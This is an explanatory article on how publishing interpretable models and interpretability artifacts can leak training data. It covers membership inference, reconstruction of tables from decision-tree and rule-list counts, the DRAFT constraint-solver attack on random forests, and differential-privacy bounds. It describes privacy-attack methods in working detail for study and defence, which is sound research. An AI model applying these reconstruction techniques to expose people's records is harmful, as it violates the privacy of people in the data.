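# What publishing model internals and interpretability artifacts reveals about training data

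## What is published, and what counts as revealing training data?

Machine-learning models are programs that computers derive from examples, called training data. Many of these models are hard to understand from the outside, so developers and independent researchers publish material that lets others inspect them, such as a model's rules or numbers, explanations of single predictions, and catalogues of the patterns a neural network responds to. Such releases are called artifacts. Training data shaped most of them, directly or indirectly, so a release meant to promote openness can also reveal information about that data, which may include medical files, copyrighted books or a company's secrets.

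A simple example is the nine-line model in *Falling Rule Lists*, which Wang and Rudin (2014) developed with a large US hospital to predict which patients would return within 30 days of discharge. The first line puts the risk at 33.25% for patients with bed sores who have skipped appointments, and the last puts it at 0.88% for everyone not covered by an earlier line. Wang and Rudin wanted physicians to be able to carry the model on a laminated card and judge for themselves when to trust it. On this dataset, it ranked patients about as well as the best method they compared it with.

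Each line of the list gives the number of patients it applies to, and the nine numbers add up to 7,944, the size of the dataset. The top line applies to 770 patients, of whom 33.25%, or 256, returned. Another line covers 291 patients who had suicidal or violent thoughts and missed appointments, excluding those covered by earlier lines, and 53 of them returned. The bottom line covers only patients who met none of the conditions above it, so a reader knows that 3,031 patients had no bed sores, no recorded mood problems, no missed appointments and no need for maximum care. *Falling Rule Lists* contains no names, and a stranger can do little with these totals, but they are facts about particular records as well as about medicine. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023) describes how to turn such a list into a probabilistic version of its training set.

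### The artifacts

Rule lists and decision trees are the most readable artifacts. They give a prediction for each combination of conditions, often with the number of training records that met those conditions. People publish them so that others can check a decision by hand.

- Attribution maps score how much each part of an input influenced one prediction: which pixels of an X-ray, which fields of a loan application. Other explanations show similar cases instead, sometimes actual training records. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, count helping people understand decisions that go against them among the reasons for offering explanations, and note that European data-protection law added to the demand.
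- Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large language model. Anyone who has them can run the model privately, modify it, and watch its activations, the intermediate values it computes for an input. Developers release weights so that others can study the model and build on it.
- A tokenizer is the list of text fragments, called tokens, into which a language model cuts its input, with rules for the cutting. Developers usually build it from counts of how often fragments occur in a sample of text. Nobody can run the model without it, so it normally ships with the weights.
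- Feature dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands, plus a residual that the SAE fails to reproduce. Publishers often add a label to each feature and example texts that activate it strongly.

Feature dictionaries are the newest of these and the most closely tied to safety research. Google published *Gemma Scope* (2024) for its Gemma 2 models. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 is meant to let researchers connect a model's internal workings with its behavior. Similar collections exist for Llama and Qwen models.

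### Five kinds of leakage

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training set. The attacker already has the record and learns only this one bit. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with an infectious disease. Anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the data learns that the neighbour had the disease. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) points out that membership is not always sensitive. For a crawl of public web pages, it may matter only to a novelist who wants evidence that a developer used her book.

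In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and uses the model to fill in the rest, for example inferring a patient's diagnosis from their age and date of admission. The victim is again the person in the data. But a model that has learned a real medical pattern will also allow good guesses about people it never trained on, and KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, observe that attribute inference is hard to separate from this ordinary generalisation. Salem and colleagues call it attribute inference when the target comes from the training set and model inversion when the target comes from the wider population. They leave open whether model inversion is a privacy risk at all.

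Reconstruction goes further and recovers the contents of training records, in part or in full, without a candidate record to start from. If it succeeds on a hospital's data, it exposes patients the attacker had never heard of. But some published "reconstructions" deserve caution. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ten attacks on image models, reports the criticism that model inversion yields only a typical member of each class. Such an image exposes nobody if the class is handwritten sevens, but it is a likeness of a real person if each class is one person's face.

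Extraction means getting a generative model to output text or images that it memorised from its training data. KC and colleagues recount how researchers extracted names, contact details and copyrighted passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Extraction can therefore harm private people or rights holders. If a memorised passage were a working protocol for a toxin, the harm would be to the public.

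Composition inference estimates what kinds of data went into a model, and in what proportions, rather than targeting single records. Most papers call it, or something close to it, property inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) mention a classifier trained on logs from bitcoin machines, which an attacker could use to learn whether those machines were patched against two well-known processor flaws. The mix of training data is a trade secret for a language model's developer, but outsiders may have good reasons to want it. Salem and colleagues, for example, list property inference as a way to audit a dataset for under-represented groups.

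### Measuring an attack

Researchers usually score membership inference as a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a fair coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker says which it was. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the simplest measure is accuracy compared with 50%. This is often restated as advantage, 2 × accuracy − 1, which runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect attack. Many attacks produce a score instead of a yes or no, and for these papers report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

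Both figures are averages, and Carlini and colleagues show that averages can be badly misleading. Suppose two attacks target the same 100,000 patients. Attack A identifies 100 of them with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right with probability 50.05% on every patient. Each gets about 50,050 answers right, but A exposes 100 people completely, while B is useless because it barely beats random guessing on any patient.

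Average accuracy can also overstate how well an attack identifies training data. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and tried a common attack, which guesses that a picture was in the training set (a "member") whenever the model's error on it is small. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of pictures it rated most likely to be members. Nearly all its success came from recognising pictures that had not been in the training set.

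They propose setting a threshold strict enough that the attack wrongly flags perhaps one non-member in a thousand, then reporting the share of members it still catches. The 60% attack catches none at that threshold. The field has largely adopted this measure. *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, uses the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate as its primary measure and AUC as a supplement. The result also depends on whom the referee picks. Salem and colleagues point out that picking people at random measures the risk to an average person, while people with unusual records can be far more exposed.

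### From membership to reconstruction

A good membership test does not, in practice, let an attacker reconstruct training data, as Wen and colleagues explain. Membership inference decides whether a given record was in the training data, while reconstruction has to search for the record. For images, that would mean running an error-prone test on every possible combination of pixels. Safety from one attack also does not guarantee safety from the other. Salem and colleagues prove that a model can resist membership inference in the average case and still be vulnerable to a reconstruction attacker who knows every record except the target.

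Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, prove that under certain conditions an adversary can reconstruct part of a training set by running a membership test on many candidate records. For a training set of *n* records and a small tolerated failure probability δ, the adversary lists *n*²/δ candidates, and the training set is a random sample from that list. The adversary then tests every candidate. If the test's false-positive rate is on the order of δ²/*n*², then with high probability every record it flags is in the training set, and a test that catches 30% of members recovers about 30% of the training set.

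With 1,000 records and δ at 1%, the list has 100 million entries, and the test must wrongly flag no more than about one non-member in ten billion, ignoring constants. At the false-positive rate of one in a thousand common in experiments, the same search would return roughly 100,000 false hits and at most 1,000 true ones.

Levi and Dagan also show that, for a class of problems called stochastic convex optimisation, reconstruction does not require searching a complete list. Any learner that is accurate on all data distributions is open to efficient reconstruction on some distribution. The proof requires the number of coordinates in each record to grow at least as fast as the eighth power of *n*, which is about 10²⁴ for 1,000 records, again ignoring constants. Levi and Dagan describe their results as worst-case, and their adversary designs the data distribution, which no outsider does for a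 hospital or an AI company. The theorem therefore does not show that an attacker can reconstruct the training set of any released model. It does give reason to doubt that a membership leak is always minor, especially where there are few possible records. For example, a four-digit PIN in a known sentence has only 10,000 possible values, and an attacker can test them all.

### Leakage compared with what?

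Advantage compares an attacker who has the model with one who has only background knowledge. For a decision about publishing, a better baseline is the access people already have. Marginal leakage is what the artifact adds to it:

*marginal leakage = success with the artifact and existing access − success with existing access alone*

Existing access comes in two main forms. With black-box access, a person sees only a model's outputs, as customers of an online service do. With white-box access, they also see its parameters and activations. A feature dictionary computed from public weights and public text adds little, because anyone with enough computing power could make another, though publishing it saves them the work. The same dictionary for a model that outsiders can reach only through an online service would give them their first view of its internals. The hospital's records were private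 before the rule list was published, so nearly everything a reader learns from the list's counts is marginal leakage.

The comparison must distinguish the model's training data from the data used to train the interpretability tool. The Gemma Scope dictionaries were themselves trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). Example texts may come from yet another corpus. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested released dictionaries on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If the paper had printed the passages that activate each feature most strongly, readers would have seen Wikipedia text and could have concluded nothing from it about what Google put into Gemma.

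Finally, an artifact may leak the input a user supplies rather than the training data. For example, an attribution map for an X-ray that a doctor uploads may show the outline of that patient's chest. KC and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what a model memorised in its parameters and what a chatbot's memory feature stores about its user.

### Differential privacy

One guarantee covers several of these attacks at once. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it for a randomised procedure *K* that takes a dataset and releases something. *K* is ε-differentially private if, for all datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in at most one person's row, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

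Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Differential privacy means that any output would have been almost as likely without your data. The smaller ε is, the closer the two probabilities must be. Developers achieve this by adding random noise during training or to the results, which usually reduces accuracy. Many systems use a looser version with a second number, δ, which *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes as a small failure probability. The hospital's rule list does not qualify for any ε, because removing one patient would always change the total count from 7,944 to 7,943, making the original output impossible.

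Dwork illustrates the limits of what differential privacy promises with a smoker named Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Differential privacy can't prevent this, because her premiums would rise whether or not she took part in the study. It protects people from the consequences of being in the data, but not from what others learn from the data about people like them.

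The formula alone doesn't make clear how much protection a given ε provides. Salem and colleagues quote a worst-case bound on the attacker's advantage, (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). With ε = 1 and negligible δ, the bound is 0.46, which corresponds to 73% accuracy in the coin-flip game. With ε = 8, it allows accuracy above 99.9%. A related inequality in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) caps the true-positive rate at e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. An attack that wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand can therefore identify at most about 0.27% of members at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the cap exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on the attack.

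These bounds assume an attacker who knows every other record. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) derives stronger guarantees against attackers who are unsure what else the dataset contains, which helps explain why differential privacy with a large ε often stops real attacks. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, because it sets only a lower bound on leakage and a better attack may succeed later (*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, 2025). Claims about differential privacy therefore need checking, and Near, Darais and colleagues wrote *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) for the US standards agency NIST to help organisations do it.

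Differential privacy has two gaps that matter particularly for published models. It protects one row at a time, but Levi and Dagan note that private information in natural language may not fit neatly into single records. For example, a family secret can appear in twenty people's emails. It also does not protect against composition inference. Salem and colleagues prove that a training procedure can satisfy differential privacy and still reveal statistical properties of its training data, so a developer who wants to keep the data mix secret needs some other protection.

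## How much of its training data can be read off a decision tree or rule list?

A decision tree runs a record through a series of tests, each on one attribute, until the record reaches an end point, called a leaf, that holds the prediction. Software often also stores the number of training records of each class that reached each leaf. As with the counts in the hospital's rule list, a reader can learn from these numbers how many training records met each set of conditions.

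Gambs, Gmati and Hurfin (2012), in *Reconstruction Attack through Classifier Analysis*, turned this observation into a procedure. For each leaf, the attacker starts with every possible value of each attribute, follows the path from the top of the tree to the leaf, and removes the values that fail a test along the way. The attacker then writes down one copy of the resulting row for every record the leaf holds, along with its class. The finished table has as many rows as the training set, and each cell lists possible values. The true data is always among the possibilities. They tested the procedure on trees trained on up to 200 records from Adult, a common test dataset of US census records. The reconstruction came closer to the full set of 200 records when the tree had learned from more of them.

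### A tree with four records

*Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* works through a small example. Attribute A is a whole number from 10 to 15, B is 0 or 1, and C is 1, 2 or 3. The decision tree first separates records with C = 1 from the rest, then splits the rest by whether A is at most 11. Two of its three leaves hold one record of class 1 each, and the third holds two records of class 0.

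| Record | True A, B, C | Class | Possible A | Possible B | Possible C | Uncertainty left in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 0, 3 | 0 | 12 to 15 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0.774, 1, 0.631 |
| 2 | 14, 1, 2 | 0 | 12 to 15 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0.774, 1, 0.631 |
| 3 | 11, 1, 2 | 1 | 10, 11 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0.387, 1, 0.631 |
| 4 | 14, 0, 1 | 1 | 10 to 15 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The last column runs from 0, where the attacker knows the value, to 1, where the tree reveals nothing about it. Each figure is the value's entropy after the attacker sees the tree, divided by its entropy before. The entropy of a value with *k* equally likely options is log₂ *k*, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. For record 3, attribute A starts with six options and ends with two, so the ratio is log₂ 2 / log₂ 6, or 0.387. For records 1 and 2 it ends with four, which gives log₂ 4 / log₂ 6,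 or 0.774. For C, going from three options to two gives log₂ 2 / log₂ 3, or 0.631. The tree never tests B, so its ratio is always 1. The twelve ratios add up to 8.83 and average 0.736, which means the tree removes about a quarter of the uncertainty.

This average treats all attributes alike, although it takes more information to pin down one of six values than one of two. A second measure in the same paper counts possible tables. Before seeing the tree, an attacker faces 36 combinations for each record, or 36⁴ = 1,679,616 possible tables. Afterwards the four records have 16, 16, 8 and 12 combinations left, which makes 24,576 tables. The logarithm of the second number divided by the logarithm of the first is 0.705.

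Some conclusions are certain even though most cells are still unknown. No possible table contains a class-0 record with C = 1, so nobody who fits that description was in the training data. Anyone who knows that a person is in the data with A = 11 can also be sure that her class is 1, because both leaves she could have reached contain only class-1 records.

An attacker who knows how the learning software works can infer more. The software that built this tree picks the best available test at each step, so it would have tested B first if B alone had separated the two classes. The attacker can therefore rule out the 2 of the 16 ways of filling in column B that would separate them. The paper mentions this kind of reasoning but leaves it out of its calculations, so its figures apply to an attacker who uses only the finished model.

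### Why a rule list can carry more

In a rule list, the first rule whose conditions a record meets decides the prediction. The paper's second example has five records with three yes-or-no attributes, here called P, Q and R:

1. If P and Q, predict yes (2 records, both yes).
2. Otherwise, if R, predict no (2 records, both no).
3. Otherwise, predict yes (1 record, yes).

The first rule shows that P and Q are true in two records but leaves R unknown, so each record has two possible forms. The second rule shows that R is true in two other records. These failed the first rule, so P and Q cannot both be true, which leaves three of their four combinations. In the last record, R is false and P and Q have the same three possible combinations.

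In each of the last three records, P and Q could each still be true or false, but only three of their four combinations remain possible. The cell-by-cell measure doesn't account for the excluded combination and gives 8/15, or 0.533. Counting whole tables does account for it. Of 32,768 tables, 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 remain possible, which gives 0.450.

Trees have no clues of this kind, because every path in a tree is a chain of conditions that all hold, and each condition narrows one attribute on its own. The rules in a list can overlap, so knowing that a record failed an earlier rule adds information. The paper concludes that a rule list reveals more about its training data than a tree of equal size. The comparison can come out differently for models that make the same predictions. A tree that matches this list's predictions needs at least four leaves, compared with the list's three rules,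 and the counts in a four-leaf version would leave only 32 possible tables.

### Optimal and greedy learners

Most tree software is greedy. It chooses the test that looks best at the top, then the best test for each branch, and never revises earlier choices. An optimal learner searches for the model that is provably the most accurate within given size limits. This takes far more computation, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that solvers for one widely used class of optimisation problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

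*Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* tests whether the choice of learner affects leakage by comparing two optimal learners, DL8.5 for trees and CORELS for rule lists, with their greedy counterparts. The experiments used a tenth of the Adult data and the 7,214 records of COMPAS, which cover criminal offenders in Florida and whether they reoffended. All attributes were yes-or-no, 24 in Adult and 27 in COMPAS. The maximum depth of a tree, or number of rules in a list, ranged from 1 to 10, and each leaf or rule had to cover a minimum share of the training records, which ranged from 1% to 5%. Each result is an average over five runs with different random training sets.

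Optimal models carried more information about their training data than greedily learned models of the same size, but they were also much more accurate. At equal accuracy, the optimal models consistently leaked less. A greedy learner makes some unnecessary splits, and each split narrows down the possible values of the training records that pass through it, even if it doesn't improve the predictions.

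However, switching to an optimal learner with the same settings may not reduce leakage. Under the same limits on depth and leaf size, greedy trees leaked more than optimal ones on Adult, where the greedy trees were considerably larger, but less on COMPAS, where the sizes were closer. Optimal rule lists leaked more than greedy ones under the same limits, partly because the greedy learner often had too few records left to add another rule. An optimal learner helps when a developer decides how accurate the model must be and then publishes the smallest optimal model that reaches that accuracy.

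The rule lists in these experiments had only one condition per rule, because CORELS could not otherwise prove that its lists were optimal. A record that fails a one-condition rule has the opposite value for that attribute, so such a list reveals exactly the same information as a lopsided decision tree. The additional leakage from longer rules is therefore a theoretical result that the experiments did not test.

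### Some records are far more exposed

The averages hide large differences between records. The largest optimal rule lists on Adult removed less than 5% of the uncertainty about the least exposed records and more than 40% of the uncertainty about the most exposed.

These figures depend on how many rules a record is tested against. The list reveals one of the 24 attributes, or about 4%, of a record that matches the first rule. For a record that fails ten rules and falls through to the default, it reveals ten attributes, or about 42%. In a tree, records at the ends of long branches are the most exposed. The same uneven pattern appeared in both datasets and for both kinds of model. Whether some groups of people are more exposed than others is an open question.

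A larger minimum leaf size gives decision trees some protection because it prevents long branches. The experiments showed no clear trend for rule lists.

### What the percentages mean

These figures are easy to overinterpret because the reconstructed rows have no names. Suppose a tree has a single split, on sex, with 500 women in one leaf and 500 men in the other. Every row of the reconstructed table has a definite sex, so sex counts as fully recovered for all 1,000 people, but a reader learns only the two totals. To learn anything about a particular woman from the tree, the reader must already know that she is in the data, and usually enough about her to work out which leaf she reached.

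The measure also assumes that the attacker starts without knowing which values are more likely. An attacker with published census tables would already have a good idea, so the model would remove less uncertainty than the score suggests. In the version of Adult used here, some columns, such as occupation, were split into several yes-or-no columns, of which at most one can be yes, so the method counts many impossible combinations as possible.

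The score also does not reflect how harmful a disclosure is. It counts one attribute learned whether a row shows that a patient had no bed sores or that a patient had suicidal thoughts.

Finally, the method needs the counts. A developer can leave them out of a printed diagram, but scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, keeps them in the trained tree, so anyone who shares the model file may publish them unintentionally. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that combines many trees and needs only information readily available in such libraries. Differential privacy would require adding noise to the counts, which would introduce errors into the reconstruction and might exclude the true dataset from the possibilities. An attacker could try to allow for the noise, but *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction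 from Interpretable Models* leaves that to future work.

### Are readable models easier targets for membership inference?

Membership inference starts from a known person's record, so it avoids the problem of rows without names. It also matters when a tree serves as a surrogate, a readable imitation of a model too complex to follow. Allana and colleagues note that people often use interpretable models this way. Naretto and Giannotti (2022), in *Evaluating the privacy exposure of interpretable global explainers*, found that publishing a surrogate tree increased exposure to membership inference. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025), in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*, repeated the comparison with more attacks.

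The researchers trained random forests and neural networks on three datasets: Adult, a set of 150,000 bank customers, and 30,000 synthetic records. They then fitted a surrogate tree to each model, and an ordinary decision tree to each dataset for comparison. They tested three attacks that guess whether a record was in the training data. The first trains imitation models on known data to learn how confidence scores differ between records that were in the training data (members) and records that were not. The other two use only the predicted class. They alter a record slightly many times and guess that it was a member if the prediction rarely changes. Of these two, only the one called ALOA works without statistics about the original data. The researchers ran each attack once with slightly noisy data from the same source and once with only random records.

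Naretto and colleagues base their conclusions on recall, the share of actual members that an attack flags. By that measure, surrogate trees were usually easier to attack than the models they imitated. The table shows some of the largest gaps and two exceptions. It also lists precision, the share of flagged records that were members.

| Data and attack | Attacker has | Complex model: recall, precision | Surrogate tree: recall, precision |
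|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, confidence scores | random records | forest: 36%, 77% | 77%, 79% |
| Bank, confidence scores | similar data | network: 25%, 79% | 72%, 65% |
| Synthetic, ALOA | similar data | forest: 62%, 84% | 80%, 72% |
| Adult, label-only with statistics | similar data | forest: 81%, 82% | 81%, 80% |
| Synthetic, ALOA | similar data | network: 90%, 81% | 83%, 75% |

Recall alone is weak evidence, because an attack that flags everybody has a recall of 100%. In the bank example, recall nearly tripled, but precision fell from 79% to 65%, so a larger share of the flagged records were not members. Precision is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tested records were members. If 79% were, an attack with 79% precision would be no better than flagging records at random. Naretto and colleagues do not report how many members the attacks catch at a very low false-positive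 rate, the measure that Carlini and colleagues recommend. The Naretto results show that the attacks respond differently to surrogates, but not how many people an attacker could confidently identify.

The method fits the surrogate tree to an enlarged version of the original training data, with labels from the complex model, so the private records shape the tree directly. They would not directly shape a surrogate fitted only to public or invented records, so the result may not apply there. Ordinary decision trees were not always easier to attack. On the bank data, the confidence-score attack with similar data flagged 80% of the forest's members and 67% of the tree's. Surrogates that imitate a model only near single records mostly showed the same exposure as the complex model or less.

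Other work suggests that how a developer grows a tree matters more than whether people can read it. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that membership risk in tree-based models is not correlated with accuracy, so developers can avoid some of the risk without losing accuracy. It also describes measurements of a tree's structure that take little compute and flag risky models. Most of the flagged models are vulnerable, but some vulnerable models are not flagged.

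Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give a reason to expect little leakage from a small tree. They count the possible trees with a given number of leaves, because a published tree cannot convey more information than it takes to identify it among the alternatives. With eight leaves and 24 yes-or-no attributes, their formula allows at most about 6 × 10¹⁶ trees, or 56 bits. A single record with 24 such attributes can hold 24 bits, so the tree can hold less than two and a half records' worth of information. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of leaves. It covers only the tree's shape, tests and predictions, so any counts of training records published with the tree could add more information, up to about 12 bits per count for a training set of 4,000 records.

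### Releasing several good models

Many trees can be almost equally accurate on the same data while relying on different attributes, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best one's, typically 1 to 3 percentage points. An organisation might publish several of these models to show an auditor what alternatives it had.

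Two models may reveal little more about the training data than one. Gambs and colleagues considered a developer who releases a second tree after adding records to the dataset. They reconstructed a table from each tree, paired the rows that fitted together best and kept only the values possible in both. This improved the reconstruction by just 0.01 or 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Hsu and colleagues tested much larger releases. They drew 100 records at random, computed the Rashomon set of small trees, and gave between 1 and 200 of them to an attacker using the method that Ferry and colleagues developed for forests. In one version, they added trees in order of how closely their predictions matched those of the best tree. In the other, they always added the tree that differed most from those already released. Reconstruction was more accurate with the dissimilar trees, because a tree that divides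 the data differently gives the attacker more new constraints than one that agrees with the others on nearly every record.

Some of what leaks this way is information about the population. Hsu and colleagues prove that the average prediction of several randomly chosen models tends to approach the true share of positive cases among people with a given profile, up to any error shared by all models in the set. This does not by itself reveal who was in the data. They also prove that changing a few records barely changes the set. If *K* of *n* records change, every model in the old set belongs to the new one once the margin is widened by 2*K*/*n*, which is 0.02 percentage points for one record in 10,000.

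For one record in 100, it is 2 percentage points, which is as wide as the margin that typically defines the set. The theorem therefore guarantees little for small datasets, including the 100-record samples in the reconstruction experiment. Even when *n* is large, it is weaker than differential privacy because it does not give the probability that a particular tree will enter or leave the published set when one person's record changes, and a single tree near the edge of the set could expose that person.

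Hsu and colleagues recommend that organisations keep a varied set of models private and publish only a few representative ones. The private set lets them switch quickly if someone finds a way to fool the model in use. Publishing only a few limits what an outside auditor can check. Trees that disagree leak the most about the training data when published together, but an auditor could use those same trees to see whose outcome depended on an arbitrary choice between equally good models.

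## Can a random forest be turned back into its training data?

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, often 100, whose predictions are averaged. The trees differ because the software considers only a random selection of attributes at each split and usually trains each tree on its own random resample of the records.

One tree gives counts of training examples but doesn't identify them. Suppose a tree trained on 100 patients shows that 40 of them smoke, and a second tree trained on the same patients shows that 30 have diabetes. A reader still doesn't know how many smokers have diabetes, or which rows of the training table are theirs, but the true table has to fit both sets of counts. Each further tree that combines the attributes differently rules out more of the possible tables, and a forest contains many such trees.

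### Two trees and four records

Ferry and colleagues illustrate this with four records. The attributes, here called W, X, Y and Z, are each 0 or 1.

| Record | W | X | Y | Z | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first tree, trained without W, has three leaves. One has two class-0 records with Y = 0 and X = 0, another has one class-1 record with Y = 0 and X = 1, and the third has one class-1 record with Y = 1. The second tree, trained without Y, shows one class-1 record with X = 1 and one with X = 0. To separate the X = 0 record from the class-0 records, the tree also has to test W and Z, which are both 1 for that record.

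For the record with Y = 1, the first tree gives no other attribute values. The second tree allows only one class-1 record with X = 1, and the first tree shows that this record has Y = 0. The record with Y = 1 must therefore be the other class-1 record, which has X = 0, W = 1 and Z = 1. Together, the trees give all four attributes of record 4, although neither tree tests all four.

An attacker who knows only the four classes has 18,496 possible tables to consider, ignoring row order. The first tree alone narrows these to 320, the second alone to 128, and both together to 8.

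### The search as a constraint problem

With 100 records and 100 trees, this matching is too much to do by hand, so Ferry and colleagues use a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. Each time the solver tries a value, it removes the values that choice rules out, and it backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. To run the attack, called DRAFT (Dataset Reconstruction Attack From Trained ensembles), the attacker needs the model file, including its counts, and the list of values each attribute can take.

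The solver has three sets of unknowns:

- *x*(*k*, *i*) is the value of attribute *i* in record *k*.
- *z*(*k*, *c*) is 1 if record *k* belongs to class *c*, and 0 otherwise.
- *y*(*t*, *v*, *k*, *c*) is the number of times record *k* landed in leaf *v* of tree *t* as a member of class *c*.

Each record must have exactly one class and can add only to that class's counts. In every leaf, the *y* values must add up to the count stored in the model:

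Σₖ *y*(*t*, *v*, *k*, *c*) = *n*(*t*, *v*, *c*)

If a record landed in a leaf, its attributes must also pass every test on the path to that leaf. Finally, when several yes-or-no columns encode one original attribute, such as occupation, exactly one of them must be 1. The single-tree method in the previous section did not include this last condition.

If every tree uses every record once, any table that meets these conditions is an equally good answer. Most forests use bagging, however. For each tree, the software draws *N* records at random from the *N* available, putting each one back before the next draw, so some records appear several times in a tree and others not at all. The chance that a given record appears exactly *b* times is

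*p*(*b*) = C(*N*, *b*) × (1/*N*)^*b* × (1 − 1/*N*)^(*N* − *b*)

For 100 records, this gives about 37% for zero appearances, 37% for one and 18% for two. A record appears more than seven times in only about one in 100,000 cases, so DRAFT ignores that possibility. Many tables can now fit the counts, and DRAFT looks for the most likely one by maximising the sum of log *p*(*b*) over all records and trees. A solution that uses one record five times in almost every tree would fit the conditions but score badly.

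### How much DRAFT recovered

Ferry and colleagues tested forests trained on COMPAS, Adult and a set of Taiwanese credit-card customers. They converted all attributes to yes-or-no columns, 15 for COMPAS, 20 for Adult and 22 for the credit data. Each training set was a random sample of 100 records. The forests had between 1 and 100 trees, with maximum depths from 2 to 10 or no limit, and every result is an average over five samples.

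Reconstruction error is the share of cells that are wrong after each reconstructed row is paired with a real one so that the total number of differences is as small as possible. Random guessing gets only 21% of cells wrong on COMPAS, 25% on Adult and 26% on the credit data, because the pairing matches each guess to a real row that resembles it, and because a guesser who knows that exactly one column in a group is 1 gets most of the zeros right.

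Without bagging, the error fell to zero on all three datasets for the deepest forests, which suggests that only one table fit the counts. With 100 trees and no depth limit, the search took an average of 101 seconds on COMPAS, 196 on Adult and 165 on the credit data, using 16 processor threads.

With bagging, the error levelled off above zero, however many trees the forest had. DRAFT still got around 90% to 95% of cells right, compared with 74% to 79% for guessing. The solver usually reached its five-hour limit before proving that it had found the most likely table. On the credit data, it found no table in four of five runs with 100 trees of unlimited depth, and the averages exclude those runs.

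"Complete" reconstruction here means recovering the simplified yes-or-no table. For an attribute such as age, a forest can reveal only which of its thresholds a person's age falls between. The recovered rows also have no names. They are still far more useful to an attacker than the vague rows a single tree yields, because an attacker who knows a few facts about a person in the data can look for the row that matches them and read the person's other attributes from it.

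### Why the hardness proof protects so little

Ferry and colleagues prove that the reconstruction problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems with no known fast method. The proof translates a type of logic puzzle into a specially built forest, so reconstructing the data also solves the puzzle. This shows only that some forests are hard to reverse. Ordinary forests are highly redundant because each of the 100 trees sorts the same records, and the solver can rule out most values early.

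Without bagging, forests of medium depth were the hardest to reconstruct data from. Shallow trees impose few conditions, so the solver quickly finds some table that fits, while deep trees impose so many that the solver has few options to search. With 100 trees of depth 4 on the credit data, the search took 6,040 seconds on average, and two of five runs found no solution. With bagging, the solver failed only on the deepest forests.

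The choice of solver also affects how long reconstruction takes. Ferry and colleagues also formulated the problem for a different kind of solver. The reconstructions were about as accurate, but without a depth limit they took more than three times as long on average, and the slowest took 75 minutes, compared with at most three for the first solver. Vidal and Ferry point out that NP-hardness does not make a problem intractable in practice, and solvers keep getting faster.

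Larger training sets took longer to reconstruct but did not stop the attack. Ferry and colleagues repeated the experiment without bagging, with 100 trees of unlimited depth:

| Dataset | Largest training set | Average time | Growth of time with *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1,500 records | 2.0 hours | *N*^1.7 |
| Adult | 750 records | 3.9 hours | *N*^1.4 |
| Credit | 500 records | 1.7 hours | *N*^2.4 |

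The reported error is 0.0 at every size except for Adult at 300, 400 and 500 records, where it is 0.1. The paper gives no unit, but it describes all these errors as zero or very close to it, so 0.1 probably means 0.1% rather than 10%. The experiments on Adult and the credit data did not go to larger sizes because the solver's Python interface cannot handle problems above two gigabytes.

If the same trends held for the full datasets, reconstructing COMPAS (7,206 records) would take a little over a day, Adult about two months, and the credit data between three and four years. These extrapolations go well beyond anything tested, and memory might run out first. They suggest that size protects large datasets for now, but a hospital with only a few hundred patients in a study can't rely on that protection.

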